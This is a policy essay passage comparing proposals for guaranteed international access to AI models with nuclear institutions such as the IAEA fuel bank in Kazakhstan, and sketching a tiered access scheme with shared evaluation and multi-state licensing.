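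The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poor countries set up cancer treatment, breed better crops and control pests. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar's main island get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. South Korea started with imported reactors and learned enough to win a contract in 2009 to build four in the United Arab Emirates. Most AI-sharing proposals aim for less than turning a customer into a supplier.

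Developing countries have long complained that the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget covers safeguards, while most of its technical help depends on voluntary contributions. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment, particularly for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many treaty members felt that a few suppliers were narrowing the right to peaceful nuclear technology promised in Article IV. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear trade with India, which had built weapons and never signed the treaty. Countries that had kept their treaty promises had reason to question what they had gained.

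India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water. Canada had relied on India's promise to use the reactor peacefully, and no international inspectors checked it. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under inspection while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. In 1990 it planned to take bomb material from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exile group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, after which inspectors found that Iran had violated its obligations.

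The spread of know-how did more lasting damage. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the Netherlands in the early 1970s and took the company's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This was theft rather than a failure of Article IV, since the Netherlands had not agreed to share anything with Pakistan. But it shows how far one technician's knowledge can spread, and AI engineers change jobs and countries more easily than nuclear engineers do.

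Researchers disagree about how much peaceful assistance has contributed to weapons programmes. Of the studies cited by Harack and colleagues, Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* finds that countries receiving the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that energy programmes also make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. Both can be right, because open trade may give a country the means to cheat and more to lose by cheating, so the form of assistance matters.

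### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The nuclear institution most like an access guarantee is the fuel bank that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. A country that buys reactor fuel abroad might be cut off for political reasons, which gives it an argument for enriching its own uranium, in plants that can also make bomb material. The bank is meant to weaken that argument by acting as a supplier of last resort.

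Warren Buffett offered $50 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank if governments contributed another $100 million, and the United States, the EU, Norway, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan provided money. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it if politics or another exceptional event has interrupted its supply, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it has a good safeguards record. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies, so no single supplier can veto the sale.

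Some governments suspected that the bank was a step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among the six countries that abstained when the agency's board approved it in 2010. The agency replied that using the bank wouldn't require any country to give up that right. No country is known to have bought from it, which might mean the guarantee works or the commercial market was reliable anyway.

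An equivalent for AI would hold copies of recent models, and chips to run them, in a few countries. It would release them to a country that had lost access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, models go out of date. If capability doubles every four months, a year-old copy would score an eighth as high as the leading model. Suppliers would have to refresh the bank several times a year, so they could quietly undermine it by not sending new models. An older model would still keep a tax office running for a few months, which is probably the most the bank could provide.

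The nuclear comparison has other limits. Thieves can copy a model endlessly, whereas reactor fuel gets used up, and the model's owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but no similar measure separates a model for fixing software from one for attacking it. Nuclear inspections also cover governments, because few other groups could build a bomb, while even a small criminal gang could misuse a model. However, the supplier of a hosted model can monitor its use continuously and stop it immediately, which no reactor exporter can do.

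### Tiered access with shared decisions

A reasonable design would give different users different forms of access, depending on how dangerous a model is and who wants it.

1. **Everyone** would get finished benefits, along with open models that evaluators had judged to add little to what attackers could already do.
2. **Countries that join the agreement** would get hosted commercial models at the same time as American customers. In return, they would report incidents and prevent resale.
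3. **Vetted defenders** in those countries, such as hospitals and grid operators, would get models with serious hacking or biological skills before any wider release.
4. **Developers under inspection** would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and the know-how for training them.

Leicht makes a similar distinction between commercial and restricted access. He thinks equal commercial access is a reasonable request, because a model that any American company may buy can't be very dangerous. But equal access doesn't guarantee supply, and he points out that the Fable cut-off didn't strictly violate it, because Americans lost the model too. For restricted models, he expects the US government to set security standards that cover a customer's links to China. This would make the third tier hardest to enter for countries that hedge between the US and China.

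Evaluators from several countries would have to agree on which tier a model belongs in. Otherwise the developer's government could keep a model at home by labelling it dangerous, or help an exporter by labelling it safe. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that two governments can evaluate a model together. Including evaluators from India, Kenya or Brazil would make the results more credible to countries that mainly buy AI. The text that the President of Finland published in September already includes a call for all regions to have access to trusted evaluation.

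Supply decisions could also require approval from more than one state. Harack and colleagues describe licensing systems for AI chips that use cryptography to divide the power to grant a licence among several parties, so that none can grant one alone. As in a joint project, the voting threshold matters. If five states hold keys to a hosted model and a licence needs all five, one state can block a customer. If a licence needs only three, blocking a customer takes three refusals. For existing customers, the agreement could require three states to vote for a cut-off, while letting any one state suspend access for two weeks in an emergency. One government could then respond to a real attack but couldn't make the suspension permanent on its own.

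As with a joint model, some of the computers and copies of the model would have to be outside the United States. The US government would give up more than nuclear suppliers did, because those suppliers still decide for themselves whether to sell a reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency controls supply only from its small fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. American officials are much more likely to accept an AI reserve than a foreign vote on every export. They might see the reserve as a way to keep customers from turning to Chinese models.

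The nuclear agency's board gives a rough idea of whether this would limit dominance or only make it collective. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the other 22 are elected. Choosing a director general takes a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes if everyone votes. Neither group has enough votes to choose one alone, so the 13 advanced countries can block any candidate by voting together. An AI board with the same rules would prevent one state from dictating decisions, but the technologically advanced countries would share a veto over the most important ones.

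A group of suppliers could also be harder to avoid than a single supplier, especially if it included both the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give countries a strong reason to meet safety standards, but it would also let the group's members decide how much other countries had to concede.

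The best protection against this is an alternative that the group can't withdraw. A country with a good open-weight model and enough chips to run it can refuse unreasonable terms, at least for its schools and tax offices. Members should therefore resist a blanket ban on open models, even if they accept long delays for models with dangerous skills. With a delay of one year, an open model scores about a third as high as the best model if capability doubles every seven months. If capability doubles every four months, it scores an eighth as high, and countries will find it much harder to refuse the group's control over the other tiers.
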